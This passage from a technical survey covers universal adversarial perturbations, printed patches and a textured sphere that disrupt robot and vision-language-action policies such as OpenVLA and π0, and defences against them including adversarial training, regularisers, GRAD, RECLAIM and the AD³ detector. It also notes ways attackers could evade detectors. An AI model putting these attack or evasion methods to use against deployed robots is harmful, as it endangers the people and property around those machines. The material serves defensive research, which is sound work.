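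They also printed an 18 cm patch and mounted it facing the camera of a real robot arm. With 50 trials per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. This is the largest real-robot test of a patch covered here, and the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The test did not include an ordinary patch for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to optimizing the patch.

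### An adversarial object

The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* puts its pattern on a sphere with a radius of 3 cm, because a flat patch may look distorted or disappear when a camera moves around it. It uses one texture for two models, π0 and RDT, and for 13 simulated two-armed tasks. The search for this texture used only the robots' behaviour, not the models' gradients, and took about a week on one processor.

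The sphere lowered average success over the 13 tasks from about 60% to 27% for RDT and from 77% to 37% for π0. In a harder version with irrelevant objects and random lighting, success fell from 33% to 2% for RDT and from 36% to 2% for π0. The paper interprets the near-zero rates as evidence that complex scenes make the models more vulnerable. But the drops in percentage points were no larger than in the simple scenes, and the models started from lower success rates.

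On real robots, with five of the tasks, average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. These drops were about four fifths as large as in the simulator, so the texture still worked fairly well when printed and under real lighting. However, none of the experiments used a sphere without the texture. Clutter, lighting and new materials alone lowered success by 26 to 41 points in the simulator, so a plain sphere might also lower it somewhat.

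The sphere's effect depended on which cameras it was visible to. When it was visible to only one of the three cameras, success fell by 14 to 19 points. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead camera, probably because they provide the detail needed for grasping.

### Faint perturbations and visible patterns compared

Like a universal perturbation, a universal patch needs no calculation while the robot moves and can disturb the policy throughout an episode. Both attacks transfer unevenly, and they transfer best between similar models.

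A universal perturbation stays fixed in the image, while a patch or sphere stays fixed in the room. When a wrist camera moves, the patch or sphere shifts, grows, turns or disappears behind the arm in the image, so the change in pixel values varies from frame to frame. A policy that could estimate a constant δ and subtract it would therefore be no better protected against a patch or sphere. An attacker also needs control of the video stream to add δ, whereas a printed patch only has to be within the camera's view.

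Compression also affects perturbations and patches differently. When Jin and colleagues applied JPEG compression to images with the fixed perturbation, ACT's successes at debridement rose from six to eight out of ten trials, close to the nine it achieved without an attack. Compression discards much of the fine, faint detail that such perturbations rely on. Wang and colleagues applied stronger JPEG compression to images with their patches, but OpenVLA's failure rate fell only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring the images was no more effective.

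## Training policies to resist universal perturbations

Universal adversarial training alternates between updating a classifier's weights and updating one shared perturbation, using a fixed set of labelled images. The method has to be adapted to harden a policy, because a policy has no correct labels and its own actions determine what it observes next, so there is no fixed set of observations to train on.

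### The shared perturbation as a parameter of the policy

For a policy, the min-max problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;J(\theta,\delta),\qquad J(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta)$$

In image classification, a δ that worked before a weight update usually still works after it, partly because the next batch comes from the same dataset. A small update to a policy can instead lead the agent into a different part of the game, where the old δ may have no effect. A strong δ can also end episodes early, so that the agent never practises the later stages under attack. Raising the adversary's budget gradually may help with this. Liang and colleagues did so when they trained simulated robots against an adversary, increasing the budget from zero to its full value over the first half of training.

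The return J is also harder to attack than a classifier's loss, so attackers usually maximise a substitute loss. The universal attack that Wang and colleagues used on DreamerV3 maximises the average change in action probabilities over stored clean observations. This loss also increases when the change of action is harmless, and the stored observations go out of date as the policy learns. A training loop that uses this loss should start from a random δ, because the gradient is zero at δ = 0.

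In principle, an attacker can follow the return itself. Since δ is the same at every step, it acts like one more parameter of the policy. The policy gradient theorem, on which PPO and A2C are based, then gives

$$\nabla_\delta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t+\delta)\Big]$$

Here the advantage A(s, a) is how much more return the agent can expect after action a than it gets on average from state s, assuming the attack continues. Replacing ∇_δ with ∇_θ gives the usual gradient for the weights. The same episodes could therefore supply both gradients, much as one backward pass does in the simultaneous algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues. The estimate would be noisy, though, because successive observations are alike, so 1,000 steps of one episode contain far less variety than 1,000 photographs.

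No one appears to have published results from training a reinforcement-learning agent this way, against a single perturbation that is updated along with the agent's weights. Such work may exist, but the best-known methods for making agents robust all use perturbations that can differ from one observation to the next.

In long episodes of the earlier control example, a constant δ harms the cautious agent (k = 0.5) as much as the one that overshoots (k = 1.5). Training against a constant δ therefore barely favors one over the other, although an alternating attack harms the overshooting agent far more. This suggests that training against universal perturbations could leave a policy vulnerable to attacks that vary over time, just as it leaves classifiers vulnerable to attacks computed for each input.

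When the readings reveal δ, as in the system x′ = 0.9x + u, a policy with memory can estimate it, but the policy has a reason to learn to do so only if δ differs between episodes. If δ changes slowly over the whole of training, the policy can instead learn to subtract the current δ, as the two-pixel classifier learned to cancel a stored perturbation. Drawing δ from a varied collection, as Metzen and colleagues did with patches, should work better.

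Results on robot control also suggest that the variety of perturbations used in training matters. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes policies that learn from recorded data and then continue learning under attack. Training under attack made the policies more robust, but part of the gain was specific to the perturbations they had trained on.

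### Fine-tuning a robot's image encoder

The closest published case to universal training of a policy uses recorded data, which doesn't shift as the policy changes. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA's image encoder to resist a universal patch and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The EDPA attack needs only the encoders' weights. Its patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. An encoder turns each tile of the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model processes. EDPA moves these embeddings away from their clean values and changes how well they match the embeddings of the words in the instruction. It never uses the robot's actions, so the same method works on different models and robot arms.

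OpenVLA failed every task under this attack. Two models that also use a wrist camera did better, although Xu and colleagues attacked each camera with its own patch. OpenVLA-OFT's average failure rate rose from 2.8% to 64.8%, and π0's rose from 14.7% to 46.1%. Random patches raised the rates only to 14.3% and 19.4%.

The patches contained shapes resembling a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image. This fits the idea that a universal perturbation works by adding features that the network responds to strongly.

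The defence alternates between patch and encoder:

1. Take a batch of recorded camera images and change the patch by one gradient step to strengthen the attack on the current encoder.
2. Paste the patch into the images and update the encoder.
3. Keep the patch for the next batch, but replace it with random noise every 1,000 steps.

The encoder's loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

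$$\tfrac12\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+\tfrac12\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

E is the encoder being trained, E₀ is the original encoder, and v ⊕ δ is the image v with the patch applied. Both terms pull the new embeddings towards the original encoder's embeddings of the clean image, so the language model can use them without retraining. As in the algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, one perturbation persists across batches and changes once per update. This method adds periodic resets, which are meant to keep the encoder from overfitting to one patch.

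The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates before and after fine-tuning on the four groups of tasks in LIBERO. UADA and UPA are older patch attacks that directly target the robot's actions.

| Tasks | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | 34.8% → 19.4% | 100% → 39.4% | 98.9% → 65.4% | 99.1% → 46.6% |
| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | 39.2% → 16.0% | 100% → 58.6% | 92.5% → 58.8% | 92.1% → 43.9% |
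| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | 37.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 73.9% | 98.6% → 91.6% | 98.9% → 68.3% |
| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | 74.9% → 50.2% | 100% → 91.2% | 99.6% → 97.4% | 99.6% → 86.7% |

Fine-tuning made random patches almost harmless and raised the clean failure rate by only 1.5 points on average. Under EDPA, however, the fine-tuned model still failed about two thirds of the time.

Hardening helped least on long tasks, partly because the model often fails them even without an attack. Under attack, the hardened model kept 74% of its clean success rate on spatial tasks, 50% on object tasks, 34% on goal tasks and 17% on long ones. More steps give an attack more chances to cause a fatal error. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA on the same tasks, with limits of 300 steps for goal tasks and 520 for long ones. If the patch were equally likely to ruin an attempt at every step, the 34%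 for goal tasks would predict about 15% for long tasks, close to the observed 17%. The same calculation from spatial tasks, which had a limit of 220 steps, predicts 49% for long tasks, so the tasks must also differ in how easily the patch disrupts them.

The defence protected less well against UADA, lowering the average failure rate only from 97.4% to 78.3%. This may be because it treats all changes to the embeddings alike, while UADA is optimised to find those that change the robot's actions most. But UPA also targets the actions, and the average failure rate under UPA fell from 97.4% to 61.4%, a larger drop than under EDPA. Resistance to one universal patch therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to another.

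Xu and colleagues do not report whether they recomputed the patches for the hardened encoder. If they reused the old ones, the failure rates make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker with the new weights can run EDPA again. Recomputed attacks were much more successful than the original ones against classifiers repaired with Democratic Training.

### Making the policy smooth

Most defences for reinforcement-learning agents try to resist every perturbation within a budget, which includes universal ones. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the state-adversarial decision process also proposed a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises a policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. For a DQN agent, Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, gives the term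 as

$$R(\theta)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

where a* is the action the agent prefers in the true state s, and B(s) contains all observations within the budget. The inner expression is positive if some perturbation makes another action look better than a*. Training lowers it until a* leads by at least c everywhere in B(s), after which the term is constant and has no further effect. With c = 1, for example, a worst-case lead of 0.3 gives R = −0.3, so training continues to widen the lead. The maximum is taken separately for each state, so a policy that satisfies the condition resists any shared δ without ever training on one.

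RADIAL, a related method by Oikarinen and colleagues, calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's Q-value and penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. It weights each overlap by the difference in value between the two actions, so confusing two equally good actions adds no penalty.

Tekgul and Marchal tested their universal perturbations on DQN agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' regulariser. The returns below are for UAP-O, which adds the same pattern to every frame. The budgets are on the 0–1 scale.

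| Game and agent | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | 21.0 | −19.8 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Pong, regularised | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 34.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Freeway, regularised | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 21.1 |

In Pong, the regularised agent kept its full return at a perturbation size of 0.01 but lost almost every point at 0.02. The agents had trained with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the Pong agent withstood perturbations about two and a half times as large as those it had trained for, and failed at about five times. Training with larger budgets led to poor performance.

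The regularised Freeway agent lost some return even without an attack. At 0.05, all five attacks left it with a return of about 21, which suggests that it fell back on much the same behaviour under each one. However, the regularised agents received one frame at a time and the ordinary agents received four, so the regulariser may not account for the whole difference between them.

Methods that train a policy to respond smoothly to its observations work less well for simulated robots. Liang and colleagues note that these methods may not reliably improve worst-case performance in continuous control. A policy can respond smoothly and still choose a route that is safe only if its observations are accurate.

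### Training against a learned adversary

A defender can teach a policy to plan for bad observations by training it against an adversary that also plans ahead. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with their learned adversary, in a method called ATLA. The defender trains the adversary while the agent stays fixed, then trains the agent while the adversary stays fixed, and repeats. Recurrent policies could be more robust under this training, unlike under ordinary training.

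According to Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, ATLA needs about twice as many steps in the environment, because the agent and the adversary each have to collect new experience after the other changes. ATLA also works poorly with images, because the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel. In a later version, PA-AD, the adversary chooses only how the agent's action should change, and the method then computes a perturbation that has this effect. Nakanishi and colleagues credit PA-AD with making the approach work on Atari games.

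Their own method, VALT, needs no separate training for the adversary. If Q(s, a) is the agent's action-value function under a continuing attack, the value to the adversary of showing observation s̃ in state s is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The defender can therefore use the agent's own critic to find harmful observations without running extra episodes. VALT does this separately for each state. To find a universal perturbation, the defender would have to set s̃ = s + δ, average the expression over many states, and choose one δ for all of them.

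Training the agent and the adversary in turn can also cycle without converging. Suppose an adversary can push a robot's readings left or right. Policy A earns 10 against left pushes and 2 against right pushes, and policy B does the reverse. Training against left pushes produces A, the adversary switches to right, the agent switches to B, and the cycle repeats. Each policy alone guarantees only 2. If the agent instead chooses between them with equal probability in each episode, and the adversary doesn't know which it chose, it earns 6 on average against either push.

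GRAD, a method by Liang and colleagues, searches for such mixtures. It keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries and measures how each agent performs against each adversary. It uses these results to calculate the best random mixture for each side, then trains a new agent against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the agents', and adds both to the collection. The method resembles the fictitious play of Pérolat and colleagues, except that each player responds to an equilibrium mixture instead of a plain average of the opponent's past choices.

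GRAD was tested on five simulated robots under temporally coupled attacks, which could change the perturbation by up to about a fifth of the budget per step. Its average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. The comparison included an ATLA variant trained against the same kind of attack. GRAD also did well without an attack and when the perturbation could change freely from step to step.

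However, some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps depending on the robot, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 or 10 million. The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium also assumes a fixed number of discrete actions, but these robots' actions are continuous.

A constant δ satisfies any limit on how fast a perturbation may change, so an agent that resists every temporally coupled attack also resists every universal one. But GRAD trains only against the adversaries it finds, and Liang and colleagues do not report testing it against a perturbation held constant for the whole episode. They also left tasks with camera images to future work. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training methods such as ATLA and GRAD require a lot of computation and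 do not scale to image inputs. They are more pessimistic than Nakanishi and colleagues.

### Detecting attacks and repairing observations

A defender can also leave the policy unchanged and check its inputs or its behaviour. Visual Foresight, a defence from 2017, predicts each frame from the previous frames and actions. If the agent's action values for the predicted and observed frames differ greatly, the defence flags an attack and the agent takes the action it would choose for the predicted frame.

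In Tekgul and Marchal's tests on Pong, Visual Foresight restored the full return of 21 against FGSM at every budget. Against the universal perturbation UAP-O, the return was 0.4 at a budget of 0.01, 5.3 at 0.02 and −14.1 at 0.05. Against the averaged-gradient perturbation reused in all episodes, it was −20.5 or lower at all three budgets. A likely reason is that the previous frames contain the same fixed perturbation, so the predicted frame may contain it too, and then the comparison shows nothing unusual.

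Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, ignores the images and watches the actions. It works in three stages:

1. From clean episodes, it estimates the probability of each action given the one before it.
2. From further clean episodes, it measures how far these probabilities normally vary, using KL divergence, and sets a threshold.
3. During play, it keeps estimating the same probabilities and raises an alarm if they stay too far from normal.

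AD³ detected all five attacks in Pong without errors or false alarms. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. It was less effective in Breakout because attacked games often ended before it had seen enough actions. For the DQN agent in Pong, Tekgul and Marchal skipped the first 400 steps of each episode, when the estimates are unstable. With that setting, most LIBERO tasks would end before the detector started.

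Detecting an attack doesn't by itself restore the agent's return. Tekgul and Marchal assumed that a Pong agent could suspend the game after an alarm, and doing so reduced its losses from ten games out of ten to none, but a robot or car can't always stop safely. An attacker who knows about AD³ can also apply the perturbation less often to try to avoid detection, although this weakens the attack.

Patch damage is more likely to be repairable because a patch occupies one region of the image. Zhu and colleagues' defence, RECLAIM, uses the robot model's own attention to find the patch. It first discounts attention to the arm, whose position it calculates from the joint angles. For each remaining region that attracts unusual attention, it tries nine edits, such as grey filling, blurring and reconstruction from the surrounding pixels. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and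 increase the model's confidence in its next action. It keeps a successful edit for up to 20 steps before checking again.

The defence does not alter OpenVLA's weights. In LIBERO, where success without an attack was 68.8%, it raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9% under UADA, from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA, from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA, and from 0% to 54.6% under Lu and colleagues' transferable patch. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder averaged 34% success under EDPA and 22% under UADA, though in separate experiments with different patch placements.

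RECLAIM's main drawback is that it lowers success on long tasks. Without a patch, success on these tasks fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only four runs out of 20. In larger tests, with 60 runs per condition, it also fell by 25 points with either a plain grey patch or a scrambled one. The average time per step doubled to 0.55 seconds, and the full check RECLAIM runs every 20 steps took almost six seconds. On NORA, another robot model, success under UADA rose only from 37% to 40%.

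Zhu and colleagues computed all the patches in advance, without adapting them to RECLAIM. An attacker who knows the method could look for patches that disrupt actions without attracting much attention. RECLAIM would also be hard to use against a faint universal perturbation, which covers the whole image and leaves no clean area from which to repair it.

Diffusion models suit that problem better because they can remove noise from an entire image. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe defences that use them to reconstruct the true observation, and say these defences resist PGD and PA-AD even at large perturbation budgets. The attacks they list do not include a universal perturbation.

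### Robustness to natural changes

Korkmaz objects that adversarial training protects agents from small worst-case changes in pixel values but may leave them more fragile than ordinarily trained agents when an image becomes brighter, rotates slightly or loses detail through compression.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that vary the size of such changes. With a brightness offset of between 3.1 and 20, an adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed almost completely, while an ordinary agent was barely affected. If the contrast stays the same, the offset adds the same number to every pixel of every frame, so it is a universal perturbation. Korkmaz's settings suggest a pixel scale of 0 to 255, on which these offsets correspond to budgets of about 0.012 to 0.078 on the 0–1 scale. Optimised universal perturbations in that range also defeated the regularised Pong agent, but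 they defeat ordinary agents too, whereas a uniform offset does not. Training may therefore have made the agent less sensitive to perturbations in some fixed directions and more sensitive to others.

Tests with fixed settings give less clear results. Korkmaz compared an ordinary agent with one trained using Zhang and colleagues' regulariser and one trained with RADIAL, on six kinds of change in BankHeist and Pong. Most changes ruined the performance of all three agents. The main exception was blur, which in BankHeist reduced the ordinary agent's performance by 98% and the regularised agent's by only 0.3%.

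Korkmaz argues that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine, high-frequency detail, so training against them leaves other frequencies unprotected. The blur result fits this explanation, because an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail loses little when blur removes it, but it may depend more on overall brightness.

Sun, Liu and colleagues reply that Korkmaz's changes make poor attacks, because either a diffusion-based defence can undo them or a person would notice them. This does not answer the objection, since the lighting around a robot can change without any attacker. Their experiments also support Korkmaz's wider point that limits on pixel values are too narrow a definition of robustness. They used a diffusion model to generate realistic false observations, such as a street scene with the pedestrians removed, and these lowered agents' returns by more than half against all the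 defences they tested.

Liang and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that adversarial training can help against disturbances absent from training. They trained GRAD agents against an adversary that altered the agents' actions, then tested them with up to 20% of their actions replaced by random ones. GRAD did better than earlier methods designed for robustness to altered actions. But the robots in these tests received sensor readings instead of images, so the result does not show how an agent trained against pixel perturbations would handle a change in brightness.
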